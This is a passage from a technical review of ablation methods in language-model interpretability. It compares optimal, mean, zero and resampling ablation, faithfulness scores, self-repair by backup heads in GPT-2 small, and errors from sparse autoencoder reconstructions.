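This may explain why the table shows an optimal gap that is 89% of the counterfactual gap for the median component, while the average optimal gap is only 12% of the average counterfactual gap. A minority of components must have counterfactual gaps far above their optimal gaps, and these probably include heads that copy names. The correlation of 0.907 is good evidence that the two methods rank components similarly, but weaker evidence that either ranking is right.

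### Circuits and factual recall

Li and Janson also searched for circuits, treating GPT-2 small as a graph with 32,491 connections. Their search method, uniform gradient sampling, learns a probability of keeping each connection and can fit the replacement constants at the same time. Among circuits with 1,000 connections, the best under optimal ablation had a KL divergence 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than the best under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best under resampling.

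Optimal ablation's advantage over averaging and resampling is roughly what the proof predicts, so it is weak evidence about whether the circuits are better explanations. The advantage was not quite guaranteed, though, because optimal ablation used one fitted constant for all token positions, while the other methods used separate values at each position. The proof does not cover the advantage over counterfactual ablation.

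The circuit that Wang and colleagues assembled by hand came closer to the best circuits under optimal ablation than under the other methods. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap only 29% lower, while under the other methods even smaller circuits had gaps 84–85% lower. A task about completing years gave a similar contrast (42% against 70–84%). Li and Janson take this as support for optimal ablation, because people chose the hand-built circuits by studying how the model works. This supports optimal ablation only if those people found roughly the right components, and Wang and colleagues' own worst-case tests showed that their circuit missed some.

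For factual recall, Li and Janson modified causal tracing, a method that hides the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and then restores one component at a time to see which brings back "Paris". The original method hides the subject by adding Gaussian noise to its embeddings, but they replaced the embeddings with a fitted constant. In GPT-2-XL, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, whereas no window of five layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. The fitting explains part of the higher peak, because they trained the constant to minimise the probability still missing after restoration. It can't explain the lower recovery in the middle layers, which makes the sharper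 contrast between layers more convincing.

### Is it the canonical choice?

Li and Janson describe optimal ablation as "in a certain sense, a canonical choice". The proof supports this for their question, because they ask about the best performance. Redwood Research asks whether behaviour depends on which activation goes with which input, and that question leads to resampling instead. Li and Janson concede that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure of importance is correct, and they rely partly on how useful theirs is in practice.

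Choosing the minimum prevents a replacement from adding damage, but it might introduce the opposite error by selecting a constant that repairs damage. Researchers who prune networks already train constants to replace the blocks they remove, in order to restore the smaller network's performance. One constant per head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small comes to 144 × 64 + 12 × 768 = 18,432 fitted numbers, which leaves a lot of room for repair. Li and Janson decided against a separate constant for every connection partly because it might increase the model's computational capacity.

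They also acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task, which resembles the pernicious divergence described earlier. They argue that a model is unlikely to contain many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, since the redundancy would waste capacity. This argument is not very reassuring for the two-name prompts, given the backup heads Wang and colleagues found.

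The constant itself may be unnatural. Suppose an activation is 1 or 2 with equal probability and later layers square it, so that the output is 1 or 4. Under squared error the best single output is 2.5, and both 1.58 and −1.58 produce it. The component never outputs a negative number, but the loss gives no reason to prefer the positive value. (Gradient descent from the mean, 1.5, would find the positive one.)

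Li and Janson answer that requiring internal states to stay on-distribution makes little sense. The value of one neuron can almost always be worked out from the others in its layer, so nearly any intervention produces a combination of values that would almost never occur naturally. This is a fair objection to a blanket requirement. However, a researcher who wants to explain the model needs to know how it reached its answer, and can't learn that from a low loss.

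In a network trained with dropout, zero ablation would measure the effect of deleting a component quite accurately, because the network learns to treat zero as "missing". But retraining with dropout would change the model under study, and Li and Janson point out that dropout encourages the network to spread each computation over many components, which makes it harder to interpret.

Finally, a* depends on the task. Like a mean over the task's prompts, it can preserve what all those prompts share, so a constant fitted to two-name prompts may do badly on ordinary text. The value of a* also depends on the loss. If an activation is 0 nine times out of ten and 10 otherwise, and later layers add it to a total, the best constant is the mean, 1, under squared error but the median, 0, under absolute error. Measuring the loss against the full model's predictions, as Li and Janson do, at least ensures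 that a circuit can't score better than the model it is supposed to explain.

### Later tests

The most direct independent comparison comes from *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025). They ranked connections by edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much ablating each connection would change the output. They then built circuits of ten sizes from the ranking and measured the area between the circuits' performance and the full model's, where 0 is best. They also trained one further model to contain a known circuit and scored how well the ranking separated the true connections from the rest, where 1 is best and 0.5 is chance.

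| Ablation used to find the circuit | GPT-2 small, two names | Qwen-2.5, two names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Optimal ablation did about as well as mean ablation on the two-name prompts and clearly better on multiple choice. Counterfactual ablation did best on all three tasks without a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because they also used counterfactual ablation to evaluate the finished circuits. The blurred baseline had the same advantage in image tests that removed pixels by blurring. The order was reversed where the true circuit was known, but the differences were small and came from a single model.

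Mueller and colleagues also did not test Li and Janson's full method. To save computation, they fitted the constants beforehand instead of together with the circuit, and they report that optimal ablation becomes too slow for larger models. Their results therefore suggest that fitted constants add little to a gradient-based ranking of connections, but do not show how well the constants would work if fitted together with the circuit.

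*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. It compared Wang and colleagues' circuit for the two-name task with circuits from three search algorithms. Under optimal ablation, all matched GPT-2 small on at least 99% of the prompts it answers correctly, but on only 8–44% of those it gets wrong. Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced 10.0% of the errors under optimal ablation and 15.2% under mean ablation.

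One likely reason is that GPT-2 small rarely makes these errors (225 times in one set of 26,000 prompts), so preserving them does little to reduce the average loss that the constant is chosen to minimise. Results were mixed on a second task, in which a small transformer completes the documentation of Python functions. Optimal ablation raised the share of errors that a hand-built circuit reproduced from 35.8% under mean ablation to 42.5%. For a circuit found by one of the search algorithms, the share fell from 69.4% to 60.0%, while agreement on correct answers rose from 65.6% to about 90%. Choosing the value that does least damage on average can therefore hide particular failures that a circuit ought to explain.

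### Learned baselines for inputs

Researchers in input attribution have also tried to replace the choice of a baseline with an optimisation. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, argues that a black image may be uninformative to a person without being uninformative to the classifier. His baseline is the input that leaves the classifier least certain:

B = argmax_x H(softmax(f(x))), with H(p) = −Σ p_i ln p_i

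Here f(x) is the vector of logits and H is the entropy, which is highest when all labels are equally probable. Gradient ascent finds B once for each classifier, and the same B is used for every picture.

Like optimal ablation, this method fits a constant to the model, but with a different objective. Suppose a classifier assigns all its probability to label 1 for 90% of inputs and to label 2 for the rest. If we replace the whole input with one constant, the optimal constant makes the classifier output probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 (assuming some input does so), for an average loss of about 0.33. The maximum-entropy input makes it output 0.5 and 0.5, for a loss of about 0.69. The two constants produce the same output only when the labels are equally common.

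Tan first tested the idea on small artificial tables in which he knew which features determined the label. Among baselines that set every feature to the same value, the one that gave the most accurate attributions was almost the same as the one that maximised entropy. Nobody knows the correct attributions for handwritten digits, so there he used a weighted vote of 17 attribution methods instead. The best baseline was again close to the entropy maximum for two networks, but only shifted towards it for two others.

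He then compared baselines by a removal test. In a fully connected network, the maximum-entropy image scored 0.321, ahead of the blurred and training-average baselines, which both scored 0.274. In a convolutional network it scored 0.511, behind the blurred baseline (0.517) and plain zeros (0.531). A version of it with one value for all pixels came first with 0.542. The test may have favoured the maximum-entropy baseline, because it filled removed pixels with that baseline and measured the resulting rise in entropy.

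Other work has optimised baselines for Shapley values, which credit a feature with its average contribution across all subsets of the other features. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) fits a baseline value for each feature to minimise the number of feature interactions needed to explain the output. Much as in the case against spoofing, the reasoning is that masking a feature should remove its effects without introducing many new ones. But the method also assumes that the simplest account of the network is the true one. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) criticises the usual zero baseline because it gives the researcher no control over the output from which the contributions start, and proposes neutrality as the criterion instead of missingness.

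## How the choice changes which components and circuits look important

Li and Janson's ranking of GPT-2 small's components changed depending on what replaced the ablated activation. Other researchers have since rerun their own experiments with a second replacement. Some got nearly the same scores both times, but others found that a circuit could look complete under one procedure and useless under another.

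The effect of the replacement choice depends heavily on whether the experiment removes a few components or keeps only a few, because keeping only a few means replacing activations across almost the whole network.

### Removing the units that respond to grammar

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, searched seven language models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters for units that respond to grammatical errors. A unit is one coordinate of the residual stream after one layer. The test sentences came from BLiMP, a benchmark that covers 67 points of English grammar with 1,000 pairs of sentences each. The two sentences in a pair are almost identical, but only one is grammatical, and a model gets the pair right if it gives that one the higher probability.

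For each point of grammar, the experiment ran as follows:

1. Run the model on 500 of the pairs and record every unit's activation at the last token.
2. Compare the size of each unit's activation on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with a t-test, and select the 1% of units with the largest test statistic.
3. Overwrite the selected units, run the model on the other 500 pairs, and record how far accuracy falls.
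4. Repeat step 3 with a random 1% of units.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues did this with zeros and then again with mean activations. The average falls in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Units overwritten | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Selected 1% | 7.61 | 7.88 |
| Random 1% | 1.68 | 5.82 |
| Difference | 5.93 | 2.06 |

They also correlated the drops caused by the two replacements within each model. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. In those five models, the mean activation was within about 0.0001 of zero, whereas in GPT-2 XL it was often far from zero. This fits the earlier formula, in which the errors from zero and mean ablation differ only by μ². Kryvosheieva and colleagues do not explain the intermediate correlation for Gemma.

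The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because of how the mean was computed. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe it as an average over all units in all layers, so every selected unit is set to the same number m. They also describe it as the value a unit typically takes on grammatical sentences, which would suggest a separate mean for each unit. If unit i has mean μ_i and variance σ_i², setting it to m gives a mean squared error of σ_i² + (μ_i − m)², and setting it to zero gives σ_i² + μ_i². When m is 0.0001, these are practically the same, whatever the unit's own mean is. If a single mean was used, the result in five of the models shows only that setting units to 0.0001 has about the same effect as setting them to 0, and the effect of giving each unit its own average remains untested.

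A correlation also ignores any change that adds the same amount to every fall or multiplies every fall by the same factor. The table shows a change of this sort. Ablating the selected units did 4.5 times as much damage as ablating random ones when the replacement was zero, but only 1.35 times as much when it was the mean. The selected units still mattered more, which is the result Kryvosheieva and colleagues set out to check. But the evidence that these units are special is much weaker under mean ablation, and almost all of the change comes from the random units.

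In the five models where m is nearly zero, setting the random units to m should have done about as much damage as setting them to zero, so the increase probably comes from GPT-2 XL and Gemma. Damage in those two would have to rise by an average of about 14.5 points to raise the seven-model average from 1.68 to 5.82. A few units with very large activations could explain this. They would pull m, the pooled average, away from zero even though most units are normally close to zero, so setting randomly chosen units to m would disturb most of them more than setting them to zero.

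The contrast between selected and random units also shrinks as the researcher overwrites more units. Zeroing the top 0.5% of units lowered accuracy by 5.34 points, compared with 0.97 for a random 0.5%. Zeroing the top 5% lowered it by 15.17 points, compared with 12.72 for a random 5%.

### Self-repair

The result of an ablation also depends on how the rest of the network responds. In self-repair, later components change their outputs after an ablation and make up for part of the loss. Backup heads in GPT-2 small did this when Wang and colleagues removed the three Name Mover Heads.

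*Conditional Co-Ablation* measures how much these backup heads compensate for the loss of the Name Movers. On its prompts, the logit difference in the intact model is 2.57, and removing the three Name Movers lowers it only to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. If the backups are instead held at their outputs from the intact model when the Name Movers are removed, the logit difference falls by a further 0.57. Removing the Name Movers therefore lowers the logit difference by 0.28 when the backups' outputs can change and by 0.85 when they are held fixed. Both experiments write the same value into the Name Movers and differ only in how they treat the backup heads.

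Self-repair also hides the backups. While the Name Movers are working, removing a backup changes little, so it looks as unimportant as a head that does nothing. The paper scored all 141 heads other than the Name Movers by the effect of removing each one from the intact model. A random backup scored higher than a random non-backup with probability 0.603, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The best gradient-based score computed on the intact model reached 0.665.

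The paper's own method removes each head twice, once from the intact model and once from a model without the Name Movers, and ranks heads by the increase in effect:

growth(u) = E(u | Name Movers removed) − E(u | intact)

Here E is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. For small changes, this is about twice the KL divergence. Growth picks out the backups with a score of 0.941. Without the second term in the formula, the score is 0.758, because ranking heads only by their effect after the Name Movers are removed mixes the backups with heads that were important all along. As a further check, the paper removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, and the score fell to about 0.40. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the Name Movers in particular, not to damage in general.

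The figure of 0.941 may be somewhat inflated, because the list of eight backups came from a similar procedure. The change in a head's direct contribution after the Name Movers are removed, which is closely related to the score that originally identified the backups, does even better (0.971). The experiment that holds heads at their original outputs doesn't depend on the list. Holding the eight heads with the largest growth lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random figure varied a lot.

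The replacement value can affect how much self-repair an ablation triggers, partly through the layer normalisation rescaling mentioned earlier. Suppose the residual stream has a squared length of 100, and one head's output accounts for 19 of it and is perpendicular to everything else. Replacing that output with zeros reduces the squared length to 81 and the length from 10 to 9, so normalisation scales up everything that remains by a factor of 10/9, or about 11%. Replacing it with an activation of the usual length from another prompt would leave the stream's length about the same, so the other components would get no such boost.

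*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested the role of normalisation by repeating its ablations with the scaling factors fixed at their original values. The backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling explains only a small part of it. Average growth in the other heads fell below zero. The score for finding backups rose from 0.941 to 0.983, because much of the other heads' apparent response had been a side effect of rescaling.

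A backup may also react to the content of the replacement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Name Mover adds 3 to the logit of the right name, and that a backup adds 0.8 × (3 − t), where t is the amount that the Name Mover has already added. The result depends on whether t counts every name or only the right one:

| Backup responds to | Loss under zero | Loss when the Name Mover promotes "Bob" by 3 |
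|---|---|---|
| The total added to any name | 0.6 | 3 |
| The amount added to the right name | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the first row, replacing the Name Mover's activation with one from another prompt keeps the backup inactive, because the replacement still promotes some name. Resampling therefore gives the Name Mover five times the importance that zero ablation does, even though both remove the same information.

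The backups in GPT-2 small evidently respond to more than one kind of replacement. Removing the Name Movers reduced the logit difference by 5% in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which used averages as replacements, and by 11% in the experiment that used zeros. The two experiments used different prompts, so the gap may be unrelated to the replacement.

### Removing whole circuits

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compares zero and mean ablation for whole circuits. It covers six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the two-name prompts and science exam questions, in five models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. A search method scores every component on each example, and a task's circuit consists of the components that score in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. The paper does this once for attention heads and MLP layers, and once for individual MLP neurons.

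The two search methods are EAP-IG and RelP (relevance patching). EAP-IG is a form of edge attribution patching that averages the gradients along a path between two prompts, as in integrated gradients. RelP replaces the gradient with a signal computed by different rules as it passes backwards through the network.

The paper evaluates the circuits with two measures. Necessity is

(accuracy with a random set removed − accuracy with the circuit removed) / accuracy of the intact model,

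where the random set matches the circuit in size and in its mix of heads and MLP layers. The specificity gap is the fall in a task's accuracy when its own circuit goes, minus the average fall when another task's circuit goes. In the main experiments the replacement is zero. In the rerun it is a component's average at each token position over altered versions of the task's prompts, in which the right answer is different.

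| Circuit | Correlation of accuracy falls | Necessity: zero, mean | Specificity gap in points: zero, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 0.97 | 0.56, 0.59 | 0.7, 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 0.97 | 0.11, 0.14 | 5.4, 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.86 | 0.49, 0.49 | 29.4, 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.80 | 0.50, 0.45 | 26.8, 30.7 |

The paper's main finding is that ablating a circuit of heads and MLP layers harms other tasks about as much as the circuit's own task, while ablating a circuit of neurons mostly harms its own task. This holds under both replacements, and the choice of replacement has a far smaller effect than the kind of circuit.

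Replacing activations with means instead of zeros changed individual results more than the average results. In Llama-3.2-3B, the specificity gap for EAP-IG's neuron circuits rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points. In the instruction-tuned version of that model, the necessity of RelP's neuron circuits fell from 0.49 to 0.36. A claim about one model and one search method would therefore have been noticeably stronger or weaker with the other replacement.

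The very high correlations for heads and MLP layers may partly reflect how much of the model the experiment removes. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for a typical example contains between 20 and 24 of the model's 26 MLP layers. Few models could do addition without most of their MLP layers, whatever replaced them, and accuracy can't fall below zero. Two replacements that both ruin the model will therefore give almost identical results, even if they would give different results when only one layer is removed.

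The rerun also used the same circuits as the original experiments, so it tests whether the replacement changes the measured effect of a given circuit, not whether it changes which circuit the search finds. The search method had a large effect on which circuit was found. For the same task, the circuits from EAP-IG and RelP shared only 23% of the heads and MLP layers that appeared in either, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

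### Why small differences grow when only a circuit is kept

Suppose the model's output is the sum of n independent components, each with mean μ and variance σ², and we overwrite all of them. Under mean ablation only the variances are lost, and the squared error is nσ². Under zero ablation the means are lost as well. They add up to nμ before squaring, so the error is

nσ² + (nμ)²

The ratio of the second error to the first is 1 + nμ²/σ². If each mean is a tenth of the standard deviation, the ratio depends on n as follows:

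| Components overwritten | Zero-ablation error divided by mean-ablation error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 101 |

A constant part too small to notice when we remove one component can dominate the result when we remove thousands. This happens in the worst case, when all the means push the output in the same direction. If the means have random signs, they mostly cancel and the ratio stays near 1.01 on average. Resampling each component independently gives twice the mean-ablation error at any n.

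In a real network, replacing activations outside a circuit also changes the circuit's inputs. If two replacements give similar results when a few components are removed, that is therefore only weak evidence that they will give similar results when only those components are kept.

### What goes into a faithfulness score

A faithfulness score measures how well a circuit reproduces the full model's performance when the rest of the network is overwritten. For the two-name task, the usual version is the circuit's logit difference as a percentage of the full model's. Wang and colleagues' 87% is such a score. Miller and colleagues list six choices that a researcher has to make before calculating one:

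| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How finely to divide the model | Layers, attention heads, neurons or smaller features |
| What to overwrite | A component's whole output, a single connection or a whole path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, a value from another input or noise |
| Token positions | All positions, or only those where the component is outside the circuit |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or restore a damaged one |
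| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had made the same six choices. Some of this variety is historical. In their recommendations for patching, Zhang and Nanda had already compared Gaussian noise with values from another input, and warned that noise could push a model's activations far outside their normal range.

Overwriting a head's whole output changes what every later component receives from it, while overwriting a connection changes only what one later component receives and leaves the original value in place for the others. Describing a circuit as a set of connections is more precise than listing its heads, and overwriting connections tests that description directly.

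The direction of the test affects which connections carry information. If we start from a run on the original prompt and overwrite every connection outside the circuit, information about that prompt can reach the output only through the circuit. If we start from a run on an altered prompt and restore the outputs of the circuit's heads, the restored information can also travel along connections outside the circuit, and the circuit may get credit for their effects.

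Miller and colleagues varied several of these choices for Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads:

- Overwriting connections instead of whole outputs raised the score substantially.
- Taking values from another three-name prompt instead of an average lowered it. The effect was statistically clear for whole outputs but not for connections.
- Overwriting heads at every position, instead of leaving them alone at the positions that the circuit specifies, lowered it.

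Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does, and others gave negative scores, meaning that it prefers the wrong name. The combination closest to Wang and colleagues' own account of the circuit overwrites connections and distinguishes between token positions, and its median score was well above 100%. The original score of 87% therefore depends on other parts of the procedure as well as the replacement value.

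Even the order of averaging and taking a percentage changes a circuit's score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts, then took the circuit's average as a percentage of the full model's. One could instead take a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 5 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 4 and 1. The averages are 2.75 and 2.5, which gives a score of 91%. The separate percentages are 80% and 200%, which average to 140%. The second method also gave much higher scores on the real prompts.

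Percentages for single prompts become extreme when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. If that difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%, and Miller and colleagues did see outliers of this size. But the middle half of the scores also spanned up to 50 percentage points, and prompts with the names in one order scored consistently higher than prompts with the other order. An average near 100% can therefore come from a circuit that scores above 100% on some prompts and below it on others.

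### When a replacement supplies a wrong answer

The circuits for two other tasks were also sensitive to the replacement. In one task, studied by Nanda and colleagues, Pythia-2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. In the altered prompt, the athlete always plays a different sport. When Miller and colleagues overwrote the whole model with averages, it chose the right sport about 33% of the time, the same as guessing. When they overwrote it with values from the altered prompt, accuracy fell to 0% because those values gave the model good evidence for a wrong answer, which Li and Janson would call spoofing.

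The circuit that Nanda and colleagues had identified also scored 0% under resampling, and much more under mean ablation. This does not refute their work, because they were looking for the place where the model recalls the sport and did not claim to have found a complete circuit. But it shows that a raw accuracy means little without the accuracy of a fully overwritten model. An accuracy of 33% would be no better than nothing under mean ablation, and a real achievement under resampling. One could correct for this by reporting

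(circuit's accuracy − accuracy with everything overwritten) / (full model's accuracy − accuracy with everything overwritten).

Putting both replacements on a scale from 0 to 1 does not make the tests equally hard. Under resampling, the circuit has to overcome evidence for the wrong sport, while under mean ablation it only has to supply evidence for the right one.

The other circuit comes from Heimersheim and Janiak, who studied how a four-layer model without MLPs completes Python docstrings. They had tested it by overwriting whole outputs with values from other prompts. When Miller and colleagues overwrote connections instead, the circuit did significantly better with averages than with values from other prompts. Restricting the circuit to the token positions that Heimersheim and Janiak had specified gave low scores. This suggests that the circuit's heads also matter at other positions, a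 gap in the explanation that the original procedure had hidden.

### Why zeros can flatter a small circuit

*Through the Looking Glass* reports some of the smallest circuits so far, and it tests whether they are sufficient by zeroing all other components at the position where the model makes a prediction. The model has the same architecture as GPT-2 small, apart from a longer context and no bias terms. It has about 46,000 components, each a single MLP neuron or a single channel of an attention head. Keeping eight of them is typically enough to produce the original token. Eight random components never produced it in 115 predictions.

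So few components are probably enough partly because zeroing the rest also removes those that lower the predicted token's logit. In this model, their total downward push is about twenty times the net effect of all components. If the net effect is 1, the components that lower the logit contribute −20 and those that raise it contribute +21. Zeroing removes the −20, so the remaining components need to contribute only 1 to match the original total, which is less than 5% of the upward push in the intact model. Across all 18 models in the paper, the median downward push is seven times the net effect, so by the same calculation an eighth of the upward push would be enough.

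This arithmetic is only a rough guide, because the remaining components recompute their outputs after the ablation and the logits of competing tokens also change. Mean ablation, by contrast, would leave the constant part of every contribution, upward or downward, in place, so the same eight components might not be enough.

The random control rules out the possibility that zeroing everything else lets any small set of components succeed. It does not show how much the zeroing helped the chosen eight, because eight random components would rarely promote the correct token at all. Keeping the same eight and replacing everything else with averages would better test how much the zeroing helped.

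The evidence from removal is stronger. In the paper, removing about 13 components changes the prediction, while removing 13 random ones does not. These removals zero only a tiny fraction of the model and leave most of the downward push in place.

### Which circuit a search finds

A replacement that changes the scores can also change the circuit a search algorithm selects, because the algorithm keeps whatever scores well. Miller and colleagues showed this with two tiny compiled transformers. In one of them, the model described earlier that calculates the proportion of "x" characters, one connection matters under zeroing but not under resampling.

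Conmy and colleagues had used these models in 2023 to compare three search algorithms, all of which relied on resampling or a gradient-based estimate of it. They defined the correct circuit as the connections the model needs under zero ablation, and none of the algorithms fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the connections needed under resampling and made all three algorithms score individual connections. All three then recovered it perfectly.

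An algorithm can therefore find the right circuit for one replacement and still score poorly on a benchmark based on another. This is a particular problem for benchmarks that compare automated circuits with a circuit that people found by hand. Unless both used the same replacement, some of the disagreement may have nothing to do with the quality of the algorithm.

However, different circuits can reflect the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by outputting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers varied how common the tokens were in the training data and repeated each search three times.

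The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but circuits found with one group of tokens worked about as well on the others, so the differences may not mean that the model uses a separate mechanism for each group. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches with the same group of tokens also gave different circuits. When several connections can do the same job, small chance differences seem to decide which ones a search keeps.

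As a check, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed that the models used different components for each rule. Their tests detected this difference, which makes it less likely that they missed one in the Pythia models. It would make sense to apply the same test to circuits found with different replacements. If the circuit found with zeros works as well under resampling as the one found with resampling, we can probably learn little about the mechanism from the difference between them.

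Their scores also depended heavily on whether they kept whole outputs or individual connections. Keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. By contrast, overwriting individual connections gave Wang and colleagues' circuit a higher score than overwriting whole outputs. The two results come from different tasks, circuits and measures, so they don't contradict each other, but they do show that neither level of detail is always the stricter test.

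### When the choice matters

The choice of replacement matters little when a researcher removes a few components whose average outputs are small compared with their variation. It also matters little for broad comparisons with large effects, such as the finding that neurons are more task-specific than whole layers. A random control helps only if it uses the same replacement as the main experiment, because the choice can change the damage from removing random components more than the damage from removing selected ones.

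The choice of replacement value matters much more when the experiment keeps a small circuit and overwrites the rest of the network. It also matters when components have large constant outputs, when backup components can react to the replacement values, and when the replacement prompt has its own answer. In these cases, a score such as 87% depends on both the circuit and the procedure. Scores from two studies are comparable only if both overwrote the same parts of the network with the same kind of values.

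## What happens when sparse autoencoder reconstructions replace activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds activations from a few entries in a large dictionary. Researchers test one by replacing an activation with the SAE's reconstruction and running the rest of the network on it, which is called splicing. If the reconstruction keeps everything the network needs, the output should stay the same, but it always changes at least a little. Whether the change counts as small depends on what researchers compare it with, and they have disagreed about that much as they have about what should replace an ablated activation.

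### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

SAEs start from the idea that a model represents far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. According to this superposition hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and only a few concepts are present at any one token. An SAE tries to find the directions. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard design:

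z = ReLU( W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc )

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation and x̂ is its reconstruction. The encoder (the first line) turns x into a long list of numbers z, called latents. The decoder multiplies each latent by its own direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results. The encoder subtracts a learned centre, b_dec, and the decoder adds it back. An SAE has many more latents than x has dimensions, but nearly all of them are zero for any given x. L0 is the average number of nonzero latents per activation.

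Training lowers the quantity

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i

The first term of the SAE's training loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards keeping the latents at or near zero. The second term also makes the SAE underestimate the latents it does use, which is called shrinkage. For example, if a single latent z has to reconstruct an activation of 1 and λ is 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + z, which is lowest at z = ½ instead of 1. A TopK SAE avoids shrinkage by dropping the second term and keeping only the k largest latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a TopK SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4.

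Replacing an activation with an accurate SAE reconstruction can still greatly change what later layers compute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activation x is (3, 4, 0.5), and the SAE reconstructs it using two latents with values 3 and 4 that point along the first two axes. The reconstruction x̂ is then (3, 4, 0), and the error e = x − x̂ is (0, 0, 0.5), which has only about 1% of the squared length of x. But if later layers compute the first coordinate plus ten times the third, replacing x with x̂ lowers their result from 8 to 3.

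Splicing is a partial ablation by Li and Janson's definition, because the SAE computes x̂ from x and only e is removed. The result may also be off-distribution, because training makes x̂ close to x but does not require it to be a state that the network could produce. If the third coordinate in the example never falls below 0.5 on natural inputs, the network never produces x̂ on those inputs. Grant and colleagues measured such a shift for real SAE reconstructions, as described earlier. The risk is greatest on the residual stream, where x̂ replaces everything that earlier layers have written at a position. It is smaller at the output of an attention layer, which is only one of the terms added to the residual stream.

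### The dispute over "pathological" errors

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions with random errors in GPT-2 small. For each activation x, he picked a random point at the same distance from x as the reconstruction x̂. He then ran the model once with the reconstruction and once with the random point, and recorded the KL divergence from the original predictions over about 2 million tokens. On the residual stream, the reconstructions raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Gurnee called the SAE's errors pathological because random errors of the same size would change the predictions much less.

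When he replaced the activation at a single token, the ratio at the affected token was still above two. The gap therefore could not be explained just by an SAE making similar mistakes at every token, whose effects could add up while random errors partly cancel. Shrinkage did not account for the gap either.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the result and then tried other random errors. Gurnee's were isotropic, or equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. So Lee and Heimersheim drew two artificial activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and moved x along the difference between them. They also tried the difference between two real activations from other text. Both kinds of error did about as much damage as the SAE's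 errors in layer 6. In most other layers, they came much closer to the SAE's damage than isotropic errors had, though the match varied considerably between layers.

An earlier study also adjusted for covariance but moved x directly towards a random activation. This direction contains −x, so the change partly erases the original activation. Lee and Heimersheim found that such changes affect the output more than changes without the −x component, so comparing SAE errors with them makes the errors look better than they should.

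To see why the covariance matters, suppose an activation has 100 independent directions. Ten have a variance of 3, the other 90 have a variance of 1, and later layers use only the ten with the higher variance. Suppose also that the KL divergence is proportional to the squared length of the change within those ten directions.

- An isotropic error has on average 10/100 of its squared length there, or 10%.
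- An error with the same covariance as the activations has 30/(30 + 90), or 25%.

An SAE whose errors also had this covariance would look 2.5 times worse than random in Gurnee's test but normal in Lee and Heimersheim's.

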